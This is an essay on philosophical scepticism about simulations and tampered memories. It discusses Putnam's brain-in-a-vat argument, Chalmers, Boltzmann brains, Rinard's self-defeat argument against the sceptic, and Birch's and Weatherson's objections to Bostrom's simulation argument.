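
### What a brain in a vat means by "vat"

Putnam's argument concerns what words refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he describes an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Putnam thinks words also need the right causal connection to what they refer to. He then supposes that every thinking creature has always been a brain in a vat, tended by automatic machinery.

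1. If a woman has always been a brain in a vat, her word "vat" does not refer to the vats outside the simulation. It refers to simulated vats, or to whatever in the program produces them.
2. So when she says "I am a brain in a vat", she is saying that she is in one of those, which is false.
3. If she is not a brain in a vat, the sentence is also false.
4. So the sentence is false either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* calls this an apparent refutation of one version of the hypothesis. It is not very reassuring because, as Thomas Nagel objected in 1986, if she is in a vat, the argument shows only that she can't say so. Chalmers thinks she can say so if she avoids words like "brain" and "vat" and says instead that her mind has always received its input from a computer simulation of a world. He argues that these more general words mean the same inside and outside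 the simulation.

He also thinks Putnam's theory is too weak to show that her beliefs are true. Eighteenth-century chemists talked about phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. They had plenty of causal contact with fire, but "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes and rejects a common reply to Putnam, which is that people don't know what their own words mean if those meanings depend on surroundings they can't check. Brueckner thinks a similar worry is coherent, while Ebbs thinks it only appears to make sense. Even if the worry is sound, it doesn't make a simulated person's beliefs false. She might not know whether her word "vat" refers to metal or to bits, and still be right that there is a vat in front of her.

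### Someone who arrived yesterday

All three arguments are much weaker for someone who has only just entered the simulation. Chalmers imagines that somebody put him into one yesterday and he now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. His idea of Las Vegas comes from the city outside the simulation, so he is wrong to think he is there when he is in a laboratory in Tucson, though he is still right that he was born in Sydney. On Putnam's theory, a new arrival's word "vat" still refers to ordinary vats, so if he is in one he can say so truthfully. He could also discover the illusion in Bouwsma's sense by leaving the simulation.

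This kind of deception may wear off. According to Chalmers, a person's ideas are anchored to the world where she has spent most of her life. Taken literally, this means a woman who entered a simulation at thirty would have false beliefs about what she ate for breakfast until she was sixty. More plausibly, her words would gradually come to refer to the simulated things around her.

Philosophers have debated since the late 1980s whether memories would change too. Suppose she swam in a lake when she was ten, and at seventy she thinks, "I swam in water as a child." Tyler Burge holds that memory can preserve the content a thought originally had. If so, she is thinking of ordinary water, and her memory is true. Peter Ludlow argued in the 1990s that a person's surroundings at the time of remembering help determine what the memory is about. In that case she may now be thinking of simulated water,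 which she never swam in as a child, and her memory would have become false.

If Ludlow is right, simulators could make true memories false by moving people into a simulation and waiting. Nobody would notice, because the memories would feel the same. But this would be an odd deception, since someone remembering a lake would still be right about the cold, the lake and who was with her. It also wouldn't help a director who wants someone to forget an anomaly.

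### A past that never happened

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that remembering happens in the present, so it is logically possible to remember an event that never happened. The world could have begun five minutes ago, with a population that remembered an unreal past. He didn't think this was likely.

Chalmers considers a computational version, in which somebody has just created both a simulation and the people in it. This reverses the Las Vegas case, because their tables are real but the childhoods they remember never happened. If Bouwsma's argument worked here, those childhoods would be no illusion as long as nobody could find out that they never happened. That is hard to accept, which is another reason to doubt his argument.

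Donald Davidson would have gone further than Chalmers. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of him. He argued that the copy would not recognise his friends or mean anything by its words, because it had never encountered anything before. If he was right, Russell's people would at first have no false beliefs about the past, because they would have no beliefs at all. This seems too strict, since they would make plans and act on them straight away. But if there had never been a Napoleon, it is less clear whom they would be thinking about when they said "Napoleon".

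Whether the memories are false also depends on how the simulators produce them. If they give the New Yorker her memory of San Francisco by simulating the city with her in it, on Chalmers' view she really went there. Her memory is false only if they got its details some other way, such as by copying them from another visitor.

### Which beliefs are false in each case

| Case | Beliefs about present objects | Beliefs about the past | Beliefs about what follows from what |
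|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, perfect simulation | mostly true for Chalmers, Putnam and Bouwsma; mostly false for Horgan | mostly true for Chalmers if the simulation includes the past; mostly false for Horgan | not affected |
| Recent transfer | false for Chalmers and on Putnam's theory | mostly true for Chalmers; some may become false for Ludlow, but not for Burge | not affected |
| Written memories of a whole life | mostly true for Chalmers; not yet beliefs for Davidson | false for Russell and Chalmers; not yet beliefs for Davidson | not affected |
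| Altered reasoning in a lifelong simulation | as in a lifelong simulation, except where she drew a bad conclusion | as in a lifelong simulation, except where she drew a bad conclusion | false where the simulators changed them, on Chalmers' account of logical words |

If the simulators implant only one memory in someone who has lived her whole life in the simulation, only that memory and whatever she infers from it have to be false.

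Altered reasoning is different because Chalmers thinks that words such as "and" and "two" mean the same in every world. If simulators make someone believe that two and three make six, her belief is false even though the tables around her are real.

W. V. Quine's work on translation suggests a limit on how far simulators could deceive someone by editing her mind. He argued that when a speaker seems to deny something obvious, we have most likely misunderstood her words. If the simulators changed everything a simulated person thought and did with "three", so that she said it whenever she counted four apples, she would mean four by it, and she would be right that two and "three" make six. To make her wrong, they would have to leave most of her arithmetic alone and change only some of her conclusions, which might then conflict with the rest.

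## Whether the suspicion of tampering undermines itself

In the First Meditation, Descartes observes that two and three make five and a square has four sides whether he is awake or asleep. He then asks how he knows that God has not made him go wrong every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. Later he supposes that the deceiver is a demon instead of God.

Someone who doubts her senses can still use reasoning to ask how likely it is that she is dreaming and to compare other explanations. If she doubts her reasoning too, she has nothing left to assess the doubt with. Repeating a sum catches a random slip, because she is unlikely to make the same slip twice, but a deceiver could make the same wrong step look right every time. Even the thought "a deceiver could mislead me, so I may be wrong" relies on reasoning, so if her reasoning is bad, that conclusion may be wrong too.

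A person who suspects that her mind has been edited can still be certain that she thinks and exists (the cogito), but she can't infer much from this without further reasoning. Descartes tried to solve this problem by proving that a good God exists who would not let him go wrong about what he perceives clearly. Antoine Arnauld objected in 1641 that the proof already relies on clear perception.

### Half a second of memory

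Godfrey-Smith thinks that philosophers who doubt the external world usually stop too soon. They suspend belief in the things around them but still trust their memory of the arguments they have weighed. He says that anyone who really doubts should suspend belief in everything from more than about half a second ago. That leaves a moment's impressions and an unfinished train of thought. A doubter working out a sum could not even trust her memory of having carried the 2. The philosopher George Santayana called this position the "solipsism of the present moment".

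Someone who doubts her memory also has reason to doubt any arithmetic that relies on it. To multiply 19 by 3, she multiplies 9 by 3 to get 27, writes down 7 and carries 2. She then multiplies 1 by 3 and adds the 2 to get 5, so the answer is 57. If a simulator deleted the carried 2 from her working memory, she would get 37, even though her ability to reason was undamaged. Two plus three is harder to spoil this way, because she can hold the whole sum in mind at once.

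Godfrey-Smith argues that suspecting one is in a simulation means suspecting that all one's memories may be made up. Simulators seem to him as likely to be the kind who rewrite memories, as in *Dark City*, as any other kind. One objection is that someone who has always lived in a perfect simulation needs no false memories, and that leaving a mind alone takes less work than rewriting it. But this objection relies on beliefs about what simulators want and find difficult, and he points out that someone who suspects she is in a simulation would have to give up the basis for those beliefs too.

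He doesn't conclude that the doubt refutes itself. He thinks nobody can reason their way back to common sense from what is undeniable at a single moment. He prefers to start from our ordinary picture of the world and ask whether it predicts that many minds are deceived. He thinks it doesn't, partly because neither research nor entertainment seems a good reason to build so many complete false worlds.

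### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists have a similar problem without simulators. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a Boltzmann brain as matter that randomly assembles into an exact human brain for a moment, with false memories. This is extremely unlikely at any given time. But if the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating at random, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber ordinary people. Anyone who accepts such a cosmology seems forced to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain.

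An inhabitant of a simulation who suspects that her memory has been edited can test it, but her memory of the test may also have been edited. The physicist Sean Carroll describes a similar problem in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). He imagines a scientist who observes the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If the radiation were only a random fluctuation, it would almost certainly disappear, so the scientist waits a second, looks again and finds it still there. His colleague replies that in a universe of random fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers making this check is also a fluctuation.

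Carroll calls these cosmologies "cognitively unstable", because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". An astronomer would accept one because of her observations. But if it is true, her observations are probably accidents that reveal nothing about the universe, so she has no reason to accept it. Carroll concludes that we should reject such cosmologies even if no observation counts against them.

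Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that they are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. Bayesians raise or lower their confidence in a theory according to how probable it made the evidence. Carroll describes a simple example. Suppose nearly all observers in one cosmology are ordinary people, while in another only a fraction of about e^(−10^122) are. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from all observers, the fact that we seem ordinary overwhelmingly favours the first.

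Carroll distrusts this calculation because the same method would answer questions that we ought to investigate. He borrows an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, humans are less than one percent of the intelligent beings in the solar system. By this method, we could be over 99 percent sure that the creatures don't exist just because we are human, without ever looking at Jupiter.

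Even if a Bayesian argument works against Boltzmann brains, it may not work against simulators. Brains that formed at random would mostly have disordered experiences, so an orderly life is some evidence against being one. Competent simulators would give people orderly lives and consistent memories on purpose.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers uses Carroll's argument to show that we can know we aren't Boltzmann brains. If he came to believe that he was one, he would have to give up the physics that was his only reason for taking the idea seriously. Without that physics, the idea would again be extremely improbable.

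Godfrey-Smith rejects this return to normality because losing confidence in one's physics does not restore confidence in one's memory. If Boltzmann brains are physically likely, many of them are following Carroll's reasoning and wrongly concluding that they are ordinary people. He adds that Carroll's argument, if it worked, would work equally well against the simulations that Chalmers asks us to take seriously, because simulators could have made up the memories behind our science.

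He seems right that losing a reason for doubt is different from gaining a reason for trust. The suspicion of tampering is also harder to dismiss in this way than the suspicion of being a Boltzmann brain. Suppose a woman finds a note in her diary, in her own handwriting, saying that somebody has been forging entries. She can't dismiss the note on the grounds that it might be forged, since a forged note would mean that somebody had been forging entries. She could dismiss it if she had written it as a joke. Similarly, if tampering produced the evidence for tampering, then tampering has occurred. But the evidence might also result from an ordinary mistake.

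### Rinard's case against the sceptic

In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Susanna Rinard tries to turn doubts about memory against the sceptic, using only premises a sceptic could accept.

1. The sceptic says that her experiences fit an ordinary world and a brain in a vat equally well, so she isn't justified in believing in the ordinary world.
2. What she seems to remember fits a real past equally well with another story. In it, her makers could afford to run her brain for only one minute, so they gave it false memories. By the same reasoning, she isn't justified in most of her beliefs about the past.
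3. Complex reasoning has more steps than a person can hold in mind at once. When she reaches the end, she only seems to remember having gone through the earlier steps. If she can't trust her memory, she isn't justified in believing the conclusion.
4. This whole argument is complex. If she accepts it, she believes its conclusion and also believes that she shouldn't.
5. That combination is irrational, so it is irrational to accept the argument for scepticism that led to it.

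To support the third step, Rinard describes Candace, who works carefully through a long proof and no longer has the steps in mind by the end. She then learns that she has taken a drug that often produces false memories. It seems she should stop believing the conclusion, even though her proof was sound. For the last step, Rinard describes a man who is sure his evidence doesn't justify believing that the stock market will return 8 percent a year. If he believes it anyway and invests all his savings, he is plainly irrational.

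She then argues that suspending judgment about scepticism is irrational too. Since she thinks there must always be some rational attitude to take, she concludes that we should believe scepticism is false.

However, someone with a much larger working memory could hold the whole argument in mind and accept it without undermining herself. Rinard replies that we shouldn't always copy the beliefs of a better thinker, because copying this thinker's would make our position self-undermining even though hers is not. The reply is consistent, but it makes our reason for rejecting scepticism depend partly on how little we can hold in mind, which seems to have nothing to do with whether our memories are true.

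Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, suggests that a sceptic could care more about having true beliefs and avoiding false ones than about being rational. This is a serious reply in cases of tampering, because a brain less than a minute old could seem to remember working through Rinard's argument and conclude that it knew about its childhood. It might be perfectly rational by her standards and still be wrong.

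### Why self-defeat may not be enough

Wright (1991), in *Scepticism and Dreaming*, considers states that would ruin a person's judgment and that she could not detect, such as dreaming or being a brain in a vat. He argues that an experience is a dream because of how it was caused, and that a person cannot tell from an experience what caused it. The same seems true of memories. The astronomer could not tell from the memory of a clear sky whether it came from the sky or from the director.

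Wright argues that the sceptic's case undermines itself. If someone can't rule out dreaming because a dream could seem just like waking life, she also can't rule out a state in which bad reasoning seems just like good reasoning. She would then have no reason to trust any argument, including the sceptic's. O'Hara, in *Sceptical Overkill*, replies that the same lack of confidence in reasoning undermines Wright's own argument. Rinard says Wright's criticism doesn't apply to a more common version of the sceptic's argument.

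Wright himself warns against relying on self-defeat alone. Showing that a position defeats itself would win a debate against someone who claimed there was no reason to believe anything. But if a person reaches that conclusion by herself, through steps that all seem right, learning that it defeats itself only makes her position more embarrassing. She still needs to know which step went wrong. Rinard acknowledges that she doesn't identify the false premise in the sceptic's argument, so by Wright's standard she hasn't done the most important part.

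Wright also points out that the sceptic "does not need to win but only to draw". Suppose the astronomer has no reason to think either that someone has edited her memory or that no one has. She still can't justify relying on it, so she is hardly better off than if she had discovered an edit.

These problems mostly affect wholesale suspicion. Candace can doubt her recent memories without contradiction because she has a particular reason to do so and still trusts whoever told her about the drug. Likewise, a physicist who agrees with Edelman that an anomaly can be evidence of manipulation might doubt her memory of one afternoon but trust her memory of the previous ten years. She could argue that the simulators stopped at one afternoon because small edits are easier to hide than large ones, although she learned that from the world they may have made.

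### Trusting computers and doubting hands

Bostrom denies that his simulation argument is a sceptical one. He starts by assuming that the world is largely as we believe, and argues that this gives us a reason to change our beliefs in one particular way. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that the argument still requires an odd mixture of trust and doubt, and identifies three claims that can't all be true.

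- **Good Evidence:** Scientific evidence tells us about the physical limits of computation. Bostrom needs this to show that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** Our current evidence doesn't support any claim that would help to settle whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have real human hands. Bostrom needs this for his principle of indifference.
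- **Parity of Evidence:** We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom defends the principle of indifference by comparing being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60 percent of people carry it, a woman who knows nothing else relevant should be 60 percent confident that she does. But if the sequence always caused red hair, she could look in a mirror for evidence of whether she carries it. Birch argues that if our evidence is good enough for us to know about the limits of computers, it should also be good enough for us to know that we have hands made of flesh and bone.

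One possible reply draws on the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, where Chalmers argues that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can too. Birch answers that simulators could simulate one person's experience of seeing powerful computers, which would take far less computing power than simulating the computers themselves. They could also give her a false memory of reading about such machines. A simulated person could be confident only that at least one civilisation could run at least one simulation, and even running one might require a computer the size of a galaxy.

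Birch accepts that selective doubt would be reasonable in one unusual case, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a woman knows that a brain in a vat has exactly the same experiences and beliefs as an ordinary person, whose scientific beliefs are well founded. She could then be unsure whether she was the person or the brain without doubting the science, because both live in the same universe and both are right about it. But if bananas looked different to the brain, she would have to doubt her beliefs about their colour. Someone whose memories of physics had been edited would be even less like an exact duplicate.

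### Adding up the possibilities

Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that his conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we aren't, we can trust our evidence about computers, and his argument works as before. If we are, one of the three possibilities in his conclusion is already true. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers argues similarly that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation. If it isn't misleading, the original argument suggests that we probably are.

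Suppose the astronomer thinks there is a 0.1 probability that simulators have tampered with her mind. If they haven't, she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she is simulated. Since anyone they have tampered with is in a simulation, the total probability that she is simulated is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

Taking tampering seriously raises the total from 0.3 to 0.37. If these numbers are right, the suspicion that her evidence is corrupt supports the simulation hypothesis instead of undermining it.

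Saying where the numbers could come from is much harder. The 0.3 applies only if nobody has tampered with her mind, so she can use her evidence about computers to estimate it, as long as the simulated world itself isn't misleading about them. But she can't simply use the proportion of people who are simulated. Suppose that 50 people in 100 are simulated, and that simulators have tampered with the minds of 40 of them. Of the other 60 people, only 10 are simulated, or about 17 percent. If she used 50 percent for this group, she would calculate her overall probability of being simulated as 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, when the right answer is 0.5.

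Birch makes a related point by changing the DNA example. Suppose that only people without the sequence reliably learn how common it is, and a woman hears that 60 percent of people carry it. She has reason to believe the figure only if she has reason to think she lacks the sequence, but then she has evidence about herself and shouldn't rely on indifference. He concludes that neither Bostrom's principle nor the comparison with DNA requires her to be at least 60 percent confident that she carries the sequence.

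The 0.1 is even harder to support. Any evidence about how often simulators tamper with minds has to reach the astronomer through her memory and reasoning. If they have tampered with her, they may have chosen that evidence. Even if they haven't, it comes from a world whose laws and inhabitants may be unlike those of the simulators' world. Experiments on mice and language models show how hard it is for people to edit a mind, but they reveal little about what simulators can or want to do.

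She could therefore choose almost any number. If she keeps the 0.3 and lowers the probability of tampering from 0.1 to 0.01, the total is 0.307. If she raises that probability to 0.6, the total is 0.72. Her total can't be below 0.3 if that figure is sound, but the calculation doesn't determine how far above it she should go. She also has to trust her memory while she multiplies 0.9 by 0.3.

Chalmers partly accepts the objection. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he says that the likelihood of misleading simulations can easily turn the simulation argument into an argument for doubting certain kinds of scientific knowledge. He denies that it leads to doubt about the whole external world. His reason is that simulated tables are real tables, which doesn't help with false memories.

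### Whether simulated people have the same evidence

Bostrom's principle of indifference treats people with the same kind of experiences as having the same evidence about whether they are simulated. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, doubts this. A woman who sees a dagger may have better evidence that there is one than a woman who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. Evidence may also be, as Quine thought, what stimulates a person's sense organs. A simulated person doesn't have eyes, so on this view she can't have the evidence that comes from light striking them.

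If either view is right, an unsimulated person has evidence that a simulated one lacks. The same might be true of memory, so someone who remembers a real afternoon would have better evidence than someone with an implanted memory of one. Weatherson concludes that a person can reasonably be very confident that she is human, even if she knows that most beings like her are simulated. He doesn't say that she has to be this confident.

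Chalmers answers with the same reasoning as in his story of the hologram zebras. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he also imagines a reliable authority announcing that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. A man who hasn't taken the drug sees a cat, but he should be only 50 percent confident that the cat is real.

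Chalmers notes that the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio takes a more radical view of such cases, on which the man might still know that he sees a cat. But even on her view, it would be unreasonable for him to believe it.

Chalmers seems right about this man, but the man's information comes from a reliable announcement. Suppose the drug could also make people hallucinate announcements about drugs. If the man has taken it, he may have imagined the figure of 50 percent, and the real proportion could be anything. He would then have no good reason to settle on 50 percent, but he would hardly have more reason to believe the cat is real.
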